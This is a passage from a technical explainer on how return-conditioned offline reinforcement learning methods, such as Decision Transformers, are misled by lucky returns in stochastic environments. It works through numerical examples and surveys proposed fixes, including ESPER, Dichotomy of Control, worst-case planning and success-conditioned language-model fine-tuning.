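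More generally, Štrupl and colleagues proved that the procedure can't converge to the best policies if, in some state with one step left, two commands have different best actions but every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. Their analysis assumes a finite environment and a perfect fit to the data, so larger networks and datasets wouldn't solve the problem. It also covers commands about returns, because the state can include the reward collected so far.

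New data don't help because the agent collects them under both commands. However well it follows each one, the two actions end up equally common in the pooled data, so every round of training starts from the same 50–50 mixture. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) described training as averaging the policies for all the commands into one and, at the same time, reweighting the average policy's actions by how likely each is to produce the commanded outcome. The reweighting always improves on the average policy, but the averaging can lose more than the reweighting gains. In one of their examples, with two tasks and a single state, the new policies earned about 13% less than the ones that collected the data. In another, with three actions and three tasks, repeated training left two of the tasks with worse policies than they started with.

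If the user cares about only one outcome, Eysenbach and colleagues propose collecting data only under the command for that outcome. With only one command, there is nothing to average, and repeated training converges to the policy most likely to produce the outcome. In the two-state example, the probability of taking action 0 when commanded to reach state 0 would rise from 60% to 69%, then 77%, and eventually approach 100%.

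For several outcomes, they train a second model that predicts actions without seeing the outcome. They divide the first model's probabilities by the second's, which cancels the influence of how often the agent took each action, and use the ratio to reweight the current policy for each task. In the example with returns of 0 and 1, the first model gives each action a probability of 0.5, while the second, plain behaviour cloning, gives the good action 0.01 and the bad one 0.99. The ratios are 50 and about 0.5, so the good action gets a much larger weight.

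The division does not remove the effect of luck. With a target of 1, the action that always returns 0.99 has a ratio of 0, and the long shot has a ratio of 2. This is because the ratio measures how strongly an action is associated with the requested return, and only the long shot can return 1.

### Why the standard benchmarks hid the problem

The walking robots in D4RL run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the same state and torques lead to the same next state. Atari games are also deterministic or close to it. An agent that repeats a successful sequence of actions from the same starting point will succeed again, so return-conditioned models could score well on both benchmarks whether or not they could handle luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues knew about the problem, but they also tested their models on D4RL tasks with deterministic dynamics. The weak results they found there had other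 causes, such as a shortage of high-return trajectories.

A little randomness may also do no visible harm. Take the example with returns of 0 and 1 again, and keep the behaviour policy's share of good actions at 1% while the chance of an unusual payoff varies:

| Chance of an unusual payoff | Model's probability of taking the good action |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

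The model does well when unusual payoffs are much rarer than good actions. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory of this effect to explain why the methods had worked in practice. They proved, again for finite environments and perfect fitting, that a single round of training is nearly optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic, and that the same holds for repeated training under some further conditions. They also found that when an environment is already random, tiny changes in its transition probabilities could make the success rate jump.

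In this theory, a model is "nearly optimal" if its chance of achieving the commanded return is close to the best possible, whatever its average return. A model commanded to get a return of 1 can therefore be optimal while always taking the long shot. The theory supports return-conditioned models in nearly deterministic environments when the command is sensible, but it does not show that commanding the maximum return is sensible.

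Benchmarks can also understate the problem. Eysenbach and colleagues compared ordinary training with their corrected version on a set of goal-reaching tasks from earlier work, and the correction made a median difference of only 3%. The median gain rose to 149% when they changed the tasks so that some actions were much more common than others, and to 62% when they made some goals more common than others. They suggest that the original tasks were accidentally easy because the data were spread almost evenly, which may not be true of real data.

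Many practical tasks have neither of these advantages. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives as examples driving a car, holding a conversation and navigating an unknown environment. Some of the randomness in these tasks comes from information the agent can't see. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets no traffic records a fast trip, but had no control over whether the road was clear. Other agents are also a source of luck. In a version of the board game Connect Four, the opponent usually plays well but occasionally fails to defend the rightmost column. A return-conditioned agent asked to win sometimes plays as if the opponent will make that mistake.

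## How far a target can be raised before it hurts

Lucky returns make very high targets risky, but low targets are also a problem because they barely separate good actions from mediocre ones. As the target rises, performance often improves for a while and then drops sharply.

Suppose that episodes last one step and the agent has three actions. The steady action always pays 0.8, the modest action always pays 0.5, and the gamble pays 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy takes each action a third of the time and averages 0.533. A user picks a threshold, discards every trajectory with a lower return, and trains a model to imitate the rest. (Top-10% cloning does the same, with a threshold that one trajectory in ten reaches.) From 300 typical episodes, the user keeps:

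| Threshold | Steady | Gamble | Modest | Model's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.533 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0.604 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0.685 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.300 |

A threshold of 0.4 removes only the 70 losing gambles. Raising it to 0.7 also removes the modest action and increases the average further. Raising it to 0.9 removes the steady action too, which is the best of the three, so the model imitates only the 30 gambles that happened to win.

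### What imitating successes guarantees

Russo explains this rise and fall with a theory of success conditioning, which means keeping the trajectories that succeeded and imitating the actions in them. With perfect training, the earlier reweighting formula applies, with "success" in place of a particular return:

$$\pi_+(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the behaviour policy's chance of success after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is its overall chance of success from that state.

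Exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate, because in every state it moves probability towards actions with above-average success rates. Russo also worked out the size of the improvement. In every state, three quantities are exactly equal:

- The relative improvement is the rise in the chance of success, as a fraction of $V(s)$, when the model makes this one decision and the behaviour policy makes all later ones.
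- The size of the policy change is the average of $(\pi_+/\beta-1)^2$ over the behaviour policy's actions. Statisticians call this the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.
- The action-influence is $(\sigma/\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $Q(s,a)$ over the behaviour policy's actions.

For the two slot machines with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, all three quantities equal 0.0001, so the success rate rises by only 0.00005. The gain is this small because the choice of machine has little effect on the outcome.

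The choice matters far more in the earlier example, where the good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad one 1%. The action-influence there is about 24, which matches the rise in the success rate from 2% to 50%.

Success conditioning is therefore related to trust-region methods, which maximise improvement within a limited distance of the current policy. Russo proved that it exactly solves a trust-region problem that maximises a first-order estimate of the improvement and measures distance by the χ² divergence. In ordinary trust-region methods the user chooses the distance limit, but here the action-influence in the data determines it.

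The χ² divergence heavily penalises adopting actions that the behaviour policy rarely took. If the behaviour policy took an action with probability 0.0001 and the divergence is limited to 1, a new policy can raise that probability to about 1%. Under one common form of the KL divergence, a more widely used measure, the same limit would allow about 16%. The penalty for dropping an action that the behaviour policy often took is comparatively small.

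Users can also use the equality to check for improvement before running the model. They can train one model on all the data and another on only the successes, then compare the probabilities each model gives the actions in held-out successful trajectories. If the probabilities barely differ, conditioning on success has brought little improvement. Russo leaves open how well this check works in large-scale training.

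### Labelling graded returns without changing the goal

Most tasks have graded returns, so the guarantee applies only after they are converted into successes and failures. Russo's method rescales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each trajectory a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A trajectory with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of counting as a success. Under these labels, any policy's success rate equals its average rescaled return, so improving one improves the other.

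In the three-action example, the labels mark about 80 successes from the steady action, 50 from the modest one and 30 from the gamble. The model then takes these actions 50%, 31% and 19% of the time and averages 0.613, a relative improvement of 14.8%, which equals the action-influence.

Instead of drawing random success labels, a user can weight each trajectory by its rescaled return, which has the same effect on average. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that conditioning on these labels is equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates actions in proportion to the reward that followed.

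These labels are safe, but progress can be slow. In the gambling environment, they would raise the average return from −2.17 to only −1.69, whereas always taking the safe action would give 1.

### Why a threshold can do better, or much worse

In the three-action example, a threshold of 0.7 counts every return of 0.8 as a complete success and every return of 0.5 as a complete failure. This usefully exaggerates the difference between the steady and modest actions, but the model now maximises the chance of reaching 0.7 instead of the average return.

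Russo's Proposition 7.1 measures both effects. For a single decision, it compares the gain in average return from a substitute definition of success with the gain from the coin-flip labels:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the substitute}}{\text{gain with coin-flip labels}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}}\times\text{correlation}.$$

$I(s)$ is the action-influence with coin-flip labels, and $\tilde I(s)$ is the action-influence with the substitute. The square root therefore measures how much more sharply the substitute discriminates between actions. The correlation measures alignment, meaning how closely an action's chance of counting as a success tracks its average return. For the three actions:

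| Definition of success | Discrimination | Alignment | Relative gain | Model's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.613 |
| Return of at least 0.4 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.604 |
| Return of at least 0.7 | 2.51 | 0.76 | 1.91 | 0.685 |
| Return of at least 0.9 | 3.67 | −0.80 | −2.95 | 0.300 |

The threshold of 0.4 does slightly worse than the coin flips because it does not distinguish between the steady and modest actions. At 0.7, discrimination more than doubles while alignment falls only slightly, so the gain nearly doubles. Discrimination is highest at 0.9, but only the worst action can pass that threshold, so the higher discrimination increases the harm.

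The check based on policy change would not catch this mistake, because it doesn't measure whether the user should have aimed for a return of at least 0.9. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.9 has the largest χ² divergence, which correctly reflects that the chance of reaching it triples from 10% to 30%.

Russo's example has 100 slot-machine arms, which the behaviour policy plays equally often. Ninety-nine are erratic, averaging 0.5 with most payoffs near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its payoffs are usually close to that. As the threshold rises, the gain in average payoff climbs well above the gain from coin-flip labels, because the good arm reliably exceeds the threshold and the erratic arms mostly don't. Once the threshold is above the good arm's usual payoff, the erratic arms are more likely than the good arm to exceed it, and the gain turns negative.

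For these payoff distributions, the best threshold is about 0.84, and the gain disappears at about 0.97. The best threshold raises the good arm's share of plays from 1% to only about 3%, compared with 1.8% for coin-flip labels. The possible loss is also small, because the behaviour policy averages 0.504 and the erratic arms average 0.5. A high threshold does much more harm when the volatile actions are also bad on average, as in the three-action example.

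Thresholds can also work less well than weighting in practice. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning an image generator on its own scored outputs. Keeping only samples that scored at least 0.5 gave worse results on every benchmark than weighting samples by reward, and on several benchmarks it did not improve on the starting model. About 57% of the samples passed, so this threshold may have been too lenient to separate good samples from bad ones, like the threshold of 0.4 above.

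Keeping a fixed share of the best samples also changes the objective. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that doing this maximises a reshaped version of the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### What the theory leaves out

A Decision Transformer is conditioned on a particular return, whereas a threshold accepts every return above it. In the three-action example, conditioning on exactly 0.8 produces the steady action every time, for an average return of 0.8. No threshold achieves this, because any threshold low enough to include the steady action also includes the winning gambles. Conditioning on exactly 0.5 gives an average of 0.5, and conditioning on exactly 1 gives an average of 0.3.

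Proposition 7.1 still covers requests for an exact return, since "the return was exactly 0.8" is either true or false. But Russo's curve is for thresholds, and performance may not rise and fall as smoothly when the user varies an exact target.

The theory also mostly assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Russo's one result about imperfect training bounds the difference between the trained model's success rate and the ideal one by

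$$\sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

$\Delta$ is the model's loss on successful trajectories, summed over a whole trajectory, minus the lowest possible loss. $M$ measures how much more often successful trajectories visit some states than the ideal policy does when run in the environment. In deterministic environments $M$ is 1, so a $\Delta$ of 0.02 can change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Raising the threshold leaves fewer trajectories to learn from, which tends to increase the excess loss. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) tests filtering on data from a real robot. On the hardest task, cloning all the data scored 0.818, the best 70% scored 0.789, and the best 50% (304 trajectories) scored 0.723. Scores varied by about 0.2 or more within each condition, so the trend is only suggestive, but stricter filtering brought no visible benefit.

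### Text generation, where luck largely disappears

When a language model writes text, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token, so the same tokens always produce the same text. If the score depends only on the finished text, a high score cannot be due to chance events that the model could not repeat.

A perfectly trained model in a deterministic environment always achieves a covered target or threshold. Karwowski and Douglas (2026) prove in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* that conditioning each action on success in this setting reproduces the distribution of successful trajectories exactly. The model's average score therefore equals the average score of the trajectories that meet the threshold, and raising the threshold can't lower that average. In the three-action example, the average would rise steadily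 to the highest score that the behaviour policy can produce, instead of rising and then falling.

A single round of training can still produce a policy well short of the best one. In an example by Karwowski and Douglas, a runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to a fast finish, which always counts as a success, and the other ends in a chasm. Both forest branches lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The behaviour policy chooses at random and succeeds 62.5% of the time.

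Half of the ridge runs succeed, compared with three quarters of the forest runs, so a model that imitates successes takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But once on the ridge, it always picks the safe branch, because no successful run ended in the chasm. It succeeds 85% of the time overall, and would succeed every time if it always took the ridge. Its first choice still reflects how often the behaviour policy took the wrong branch at the fork, a mistake the model no longer makes. Retraining the model on its own runs would raise the probability of taking the ridge to 47%, and further rounds would raise it more.

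The 3/4 chance works like labeling a slow finish, which scores 0.75, with a weighted coin flip. If the user instead kept only runs that scored 1, all of them would take the ridge and the safe branch, and one round of training would produce the best policy. A strict threshold is better here because the environment has no randomness.

Success conditioning is common in language-model training. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. STaR, for example, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats STaR and the related methods ReST and ReST-EM as supervised learning weighted by reward. Unlike offline reinforcement learning, these methods can generate new data and repeat the process. According to *Beyond Human Data* (2023), each round of an idealised ReST-EM improves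 or preserves a lower bound on the log-probability of a high reward.

Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, compared filtering with a Decision Transformer for writing customer-service replies. A reply counted as a success if its automated similarity to the human agent's actual reply was at least 0.6. Both methods learned from replies generated by a base model. With 80% of the generated data, the success rates were:

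| Dataset | Base model | Fine-tuned on all replies | Fine-tuned on successes | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 27.6% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| MultiWoz | 13.0% | 16.3% | 17.9% | 17.1% |
| TaskMaster-3 | 44.6% | 45.0% | 45.3% | 46.0% |

With only 20% of the data, the Decision Transformer beat filtering on all three datasets, by 2 points on MultiWoz. Sodhi and colleagues explain that filtering throws away the failures, while a return-conditioned model can still learn from them.

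They also varied the threshold for filtering on ABCD. As it got stricter, the average similarity score rose and then fell, even though text generation is deterministic. At the strictest threshold, only the human replies qualified. The base model had already trained on those, so filtering left no useful new examples and the result was close to the base model's.

A high score can also result from flawed scoring. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of language feedback in training, identifies the quality of the filter as a critical bottleneck. When the same model writes and judges the answers, training can amplify its biases. A stricter threshold then selects the answers that the judge overrates most, along with the truly good ones.

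Luck matters again when success depends on information the model lacks. A model may correctly guess the answer to a factual question by chance. The same answer would be right if that question came up again, but guessing would fail on most other questions. Search tools and other agents also introduce events the model cannot control.

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Don't lie to your friends*. They trained a language model by having copies of it answer questions together. One copy passed each question to two helpers, which could search Wikipedia or medical abstracts, or give an answer marked as uncertain. The reward was the accuracy of the final answer minus a penalty for each search.

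Suppose guessing is right 20% of the time, searching is right 80% of the time, and each search lowers the reward by 0.1. A correct guess then gets a reward of 1 and a correct search gets 0.9, so training on the highest-reward attempt would teach the model to guess. Eisenstein and colleagues instead grouped the attempts at each question by the sequence of actions taken, such as asking, searching and answering, and averaged the reward within each group. In this example, guessing averages 0.2 and searching averages 0.7. If the best group's average exceeded a threshold, they trained on the highest-reward attempt from that group, so a guess was no longer chosen just because it happened to be right once.

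## Conditioning on what the agent controls

Grouping attempts by their sequence of actions, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, fails when later actions depend on chance events. Suppose some drivers overtake on a blind bend and brake only if they meet a car. The trips where they overtook and never braked all had a clear road, so the average for that group still reflects good luck. A fair average would also include the trips where the same way of driving led to sudden braking.

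### When a label is safe to condition on

Let $I(\tau)$ be any label computed from a trajectory $\tau$, such as its return, its final state or the number of the group it belongs to. A model learns to predict the recorded actions from this label and the history so far, and the user then asks it for the label $z$. The main theorem of *You Can't Count on Luck* assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a label that sometimes occurs in the data. Under these assumptions, the model achieves $z$ in every episode if and only if, at every step,

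$$P_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t,\,I=z)=P_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t).$$

Given the history and actions, the label must provide no further information about the next state. The earlier result about returns is the special case where $I$ is the return.

The proof factors the probability of a trajectory into action probabilities and transition probabilities. The model's action probabilities match those in the trajectories labelled $z$. If the equation holds, the environment's transition probabilities do too, so running the model reproduces the distribution of those trajectories, all of which have the label $z$. Conversely, if every trajectory the model generates has the label $z$, knowing the label adds no information about the next state.

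The model needs the full history. An early draft of the theorem allowed models that see only the current state, but *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and both first choices lead to the same state. The sequences 00 and 11 form one group, and 01 and 10 form a second. When a model without memory is asked for the first group, it picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at both steps, so half its episodes belong in the second group.

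Yang and colleagues also proved that a memoryless model still matches the group's average return, provided that rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, and that the label gives no further information about the reward or the next state. To add numbers to their example, suppose the first choice earns a reward of 5 if it is 1, and the second earns 5 if it is 0. Both 00 and 11 then return 5. The memoryless model produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 with equal probability, for returns of 5, 0, 10 and 5, which also average 5.

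### ESPER

*You Can't Count on Luck* also introduced a method called ESPER, short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations, which learns suitable groups from the data. It has three phases:

1. **Clustering.** A neural network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a group.
2. **Averaging.** A second network learns the average return of each group. To label individual steps, it uses the remainder of the trajectory from that step.
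3. **Training the policy.** A return-conditioned model, such as a Decision Transformer, learns to predict actions from these averages instead of the recorded returns.

The clustering phase also trains two helper networks. One predicts actions from the state and group, and the other predicts the next state from the history, the action and the group. The clustering network minimises

$$\beta_{\text{act}}\times(\text{action error})-\beta_{\text{adv}}\times(\text{next-state error}),$$

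while the next-state predictor minimises its own error. This training is called adversarial because the two networks have opposing objectives. If a group contains only lucky trajectories, the next-state predictor can use the group number to improve its predictions, and the clustering loss rises. The action term is necessary because putting every trajectory in one group would also hide all information about luck.

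In the gambling environment, the clustering loss favours grouping by action. The experiments there used $\beta_{\text{act}}=0.01$ and $\beta_{\text{adv}}=1$. If the next state shows the payoff and both predictors output exact probabilities, the average losses are:

| Grouping | Action error | Next-state error | Clustering loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group for everything | 1.10 | 0.46 | −0.45 |
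| One group per action | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 |
| Separate groups for wins and losses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping by action has the lowest loss. The averaging phase then labels the large gamble −5, the small gamble −2.5 and the safe action 1, which are the same labels Schmidhuber's averages would give. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore always takes the safe action.

The gambling environment is an easy test of the clustering because, in practice, the averaging network also receives the first state and action. These would be enough to find the three averages here even if all the trajectories were in one group. Bad clustering can still do harm, since agents across several training settings earned less when their groups helped to predict the next state.

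### ESPER's results

Two larger tests in *You Can't Count on Luck* used games with more than one decision. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It moves first and can always win with perfect play, or it can try to fill the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent doesn't block it. The training data had a million steps, half from a strong player that occasionally moved at random and half from a player that only used the rightmost column.

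The other game was a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles and new tiles appear in random places. Creating a 128 tile earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The dataset contained five million steps from a mixture of a trained expert and a random player.

The table shows the average return over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The return-conditioned model was a Decision Transformer. For both it and ESPER, the table gives the best scores among the targets tried.

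| Task | ESPER | Return conditioning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.0 (0.0) | −0.02 (0.24) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Connect Four | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.07) | 0.61 (0.05) |
| 2048 | 0.81 (0.06) | 0.57 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.09) |

The Connect Four score for return conditioning is uncertain. It is 0.80 in the paper's table, but the highest average reported in the text is 0.2, or about 60% wins. A version with a simple feed-forward network scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than all three figures, but the size of its lead is unclear. The comparison with CQL may also favour ESPER, because ESPER's settings were tuned separately for each task, while CQL ran with a software library's defaults.

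ESPER also improved target alignment. In the game 2048, changing the target could set its win rate anywhere from 30% to 80%. Unlike the return-conditioned model, it came closer to the target with more data.

In a deterministic environment, the group number doesn't improve next-state prediction, so the ideal clustering gives each trajectory its own group. ESPER then becomes ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL walking-robot datasets, ESPER averaged 64.2 and the Decision Transformer averaged 62.7.

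### Dichotomy of Control

Dichotomy of Control, the method that Yang and colleagues proposed, conditions on a learned description of the future, $z$, instead of a return. One network produces $z$ from a recorded trajectory, and the policy learns to predict the recorded actions from $z$ and the history $h_t$. The training enforces two constraints:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;z\mid h_t,s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};z\mid h_t,s_t,a_t)=0.$$

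Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. In the gambling environment, a description such as "took the large gamble" satisfies both constraints, but the return does not, because it reveals whether the gamble won, which is one bit of information about the payoff. The method estimates MI with another network and adds it to the loss as a penalty.

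Another network learns $V(z)$, the average return of trajectories with the description $z$. At test time, the program samples many plausible descriptions for the starting state and gives the policy the one with the highest $V(z)$, so the user does not choose a target return. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one action returns 100 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, while another always returns 10. The method chooses the second action because its average return is 10, compared with 1 for the first. A return-conditioned model asked for the maximum return in the dataset would choose the first action.

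If both constraints hold, the data reflect the environment's true probabilities, and training is perfect, then $V(z)$ equals the average return the policy will achieve. This holds for every description with positive probability in the data.

Yang and colleagues first tested Dichotomy of Control on the example where no target return makes the model reliably choose the good action. That action usually gives a reward of 1, but the behaviour policy rarely takes it. They trained on 1,000 samples and varied the chance of an unusual reward from 10% to 50%. Return conditioning chose each action about equally often, as the formula predicts. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average reward at every setting, over five runs.

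The next experiment used FrozenLake, a small grid world where the agent sometimes slides sideways on the ice instead of moving as intended. The training data contained only 100 trajectories, from a policy that sometimes acted at random. The Decision Transformer's target return was fixed at 1, the return for reaching the goal. With 30% random actions in the data, it performed similarly to Dichotomy of Control. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control was better at every level of slipperiness, and with 70% the Decision Transformer had little advantage over behaviour cloning.

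A third method in these tests learned a description of the future but limited the total information in it, not just the information about luck. Yang and colleagues explain that no limit works well, because a strict one removes useful information about the actions and a loose one keeps information about luck. On simulated robots with random disturbances, this method and Dichotomy of Control both generally beat the Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control helped more on harder tasks such as Humanoid.

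### Planning for bad luck

Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the policy and the environment in separate models. The policy model proposes several ways for the agent to behave, and the world model proposes several ways for the environment to respond. The program predicts a return $\hat R_{ij}$ for every combination of behaviour $i$ and response $j$, and chooses

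$$\max_i\min_j \hat R_{ij},$$

the behaviour with the best worst case. It carries out the first action and plans again at the next step. With at most 16 behaviours and 16 responses, there are no more than 256 combinations to check.

Suppose one action returns 10 or −10 and another returns 6 or 4, with equal probability in each case. A model asked for a return of 10 takes the first action and averages 0. Worst-case planning takes the second action, because its worst return is 4 rather than −10, and averages 5.

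Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another vehicle that brakes hard on half of the trips and speeds away on the rest, and the follower cannot predict which it will do. The reward is the distance travelled, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness.

| Method | Average return | Trips without a crash |
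|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, target set to the dataset maximum | 28.5 | 50% |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the best controller's average | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% |
| Separate models with worst-case planning | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100% |

When its target was the maximum return in the dataset, the Decision Transformer crashed every time the vehicle ahead braked. Using the best controller's average return as the target was safer but made the agent too cautious when the vehicle ahead sped away. Worst-case planning matched the best controller without needing a target return.

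The advantage was smaller in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. On unfamiliar routes in dense traffic, worst-case planning completed 96.3% of trips, compared with 92.0% for a Decision Transformer asked for the maximum, 96.0% for one with a tuned target and 99.0% for IQL. On a harder set of routes, the tuned Decision Transformer, which required test drives to tune its target, had the highest average score, 70.4 to 68.5, though the difference was well within the variation between the three runs.

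Planning for the worst case also changes the objective. An action that returns 10 90% of the time and 0 otherwise has a worst case of 0, so the planner would choose an action that always returns 1. This may suit driving, but it lowers the average return from 9 to 1. The planner also accounts only for the responses that its world model has learned to produce.

### Holding the environment fixed

The mistake and a correction for it were already known from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step a binary variable for whether the step was "optimal", with a probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. It derives the agent's policy by assuming that every step was optimal and inferring which actions led to that outcome.

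In a deterministic environment, this produces a softened version of ordinary value-based learning. With chance involved, the value of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\exp V(s')\right].$$

The exponential gives the best outcomes far more weight than the others. Levine explains that the inference assumes the agent can partly control the environment, as if it could make a risky action's bad outcomes less likely. The correction fixes the transition probabilities at their true values and infers only the policy, which gives

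$$Q(s,a)=r+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[V(s')\right].$$

The two actions from the worst-case planning example show the difference. The policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\exp Q$:

| Action | Optimistic value | Probability | Corrected value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 10 or −10 | 9.31 | 98% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Returns 6 or 4 | 5.43 | 2% | 5 | 99.3% |

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control make the same correction by choosing labels that leave the transition probabilities unchanged, so that conditioning on a label affects only the actions. Levine's version instead requires the average value of the next state, which value-based methods such as CQL and IQL estimate.

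### When the opponent changes

Average returns are reliable only if the environment behaves at test time as it did in the data. In the Connect Four data, the opponent fails to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time, so ESPER's averages would be too high against an opponent that always defended it.

Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, examined this problem in a game where the opponent had played at random during data collection. One action had the higher average return against random play, but a strong opponent could hold its return to 0, while the other action guaranteed at least 1. Models conditioned on average returns preferred the first action. The paper's method, ARDT, instead labels each action with the return that would follow if the opponent chose its most damaging recorded reply and the agent then responded as well as possible.

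*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) shows that this label can again reflect luck when the game itself is random. In its main example, if the opponent replies well and the agent then plays its best move, a risky action yields a return of 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10%. That averages 6, while the safe actions yield 8. ARDT can overvalue the risky action because of the rare 15. The newer method, CART, averages over the chance events before it considers the opponent's worst reply. It had the highest average worst-case return across five games, though all five were small and artificial, and the training data covered every possible trajectory.

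### What the fixes still require

ESPER can remove only the luck that its next-state predictor can detect. If the predictor is too weak to learn that a group contains only clear roads, its error will not fall and the clustering network will not be penalised. *You Can't Count on Luck* acknowledges this limit, and adds that adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and that different runs can produce different groups. The number of groups and the balance between the two losses also needed tuning for each task. Measuring whether the group numbers improve next-state predictions on held-out data can reveal remaining luck without new episodes, although a weak predictor could miss it too.

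Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER ignores randomness in rewards, since its penalty covers only the next state. This may matter less than it seems, because the clustering network in the published pseudocode takes states and actions as input, but not rewards. A random payoff that affects nothing else therefore cannot influence the grouping. Yang and colleagues point out that two groups with different behaviour can have the same average return, and a policy conditioned on that average will mix them. With continuous actions, the policy can then choose an in-between action that neither group used.

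Average returns are also useful only if they are estimated accurately. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) tested the Q-learning Decision Transformer, which replaces recorded returns with labels based on CQL's value estimates. In a simulated mobile network, the return the model achieved did not follow the target well at either low or high randomness.

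Users can still ask for too much after luck is removed from the labels. In the gambling environment, ESPER's highest label is 1, so a request for 5 is further from the training data than it was with the original returns. Users can, however, look up the highest label before choosing a target. Dichotomy of Control avoids arbitrary requests by choosing among descriptions it has learned, but picking the highest of many estimates favours overestimates.

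Better labels also do not create better behaviour than the data contain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching, so it may not learn to combine the good start of one trajectory with the good finish of another.

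## When the best returns are rare or split across trajectories

High targets can also fail when luck plays no part. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained model achieves any target that the behaviour policy sometimes reaches. But the best returns may be so rare that a real network never learns how to get them. Or no recorded trajectory may have achieved them, even though the data include examples of every part.

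### Why rare returns are hard to learn

Brandfonbrener and colleagues bounded the damage from imperfect training in their Theorem 2. If $\pi_f$ is the perfectly trained model and $\hat\pi_f$ is the real network with the same targets, then

$$J(\pi_f)-J(\hat\pi_f)\le\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

$J$ is the average return and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. $L$ measures how far the network's action probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the states and returns in the data. $C$ is the largest factor by which the perfect model visits any state more often than the behaviour policy does. $\alpha$ is still the return coverage of the target, but the theorem now requires it in every state, not just at the start.

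The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because training averages the error over all returns, while the user asks for only one. Suppose the network's action probabilities are off by 0.001 on average. If half the data have the target return, the error for that return can be at most 0.002. If only 1% do, it can be as high as 0.1. If 0.1% do, the network could be completely wrong about the target return and have the same average error.

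Here, unlike in Theorem 1, low coverage does harm even in a deterministic environment. The bound also shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so offsetting a tenfold drop in coverage would take 10,000 times as much data. That rate may be pessimistic, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could improve it. A network may also learn about high returns partly from low-return trajectories, if good behaviour changes little from one return to the next.

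### A good first action that looks bad

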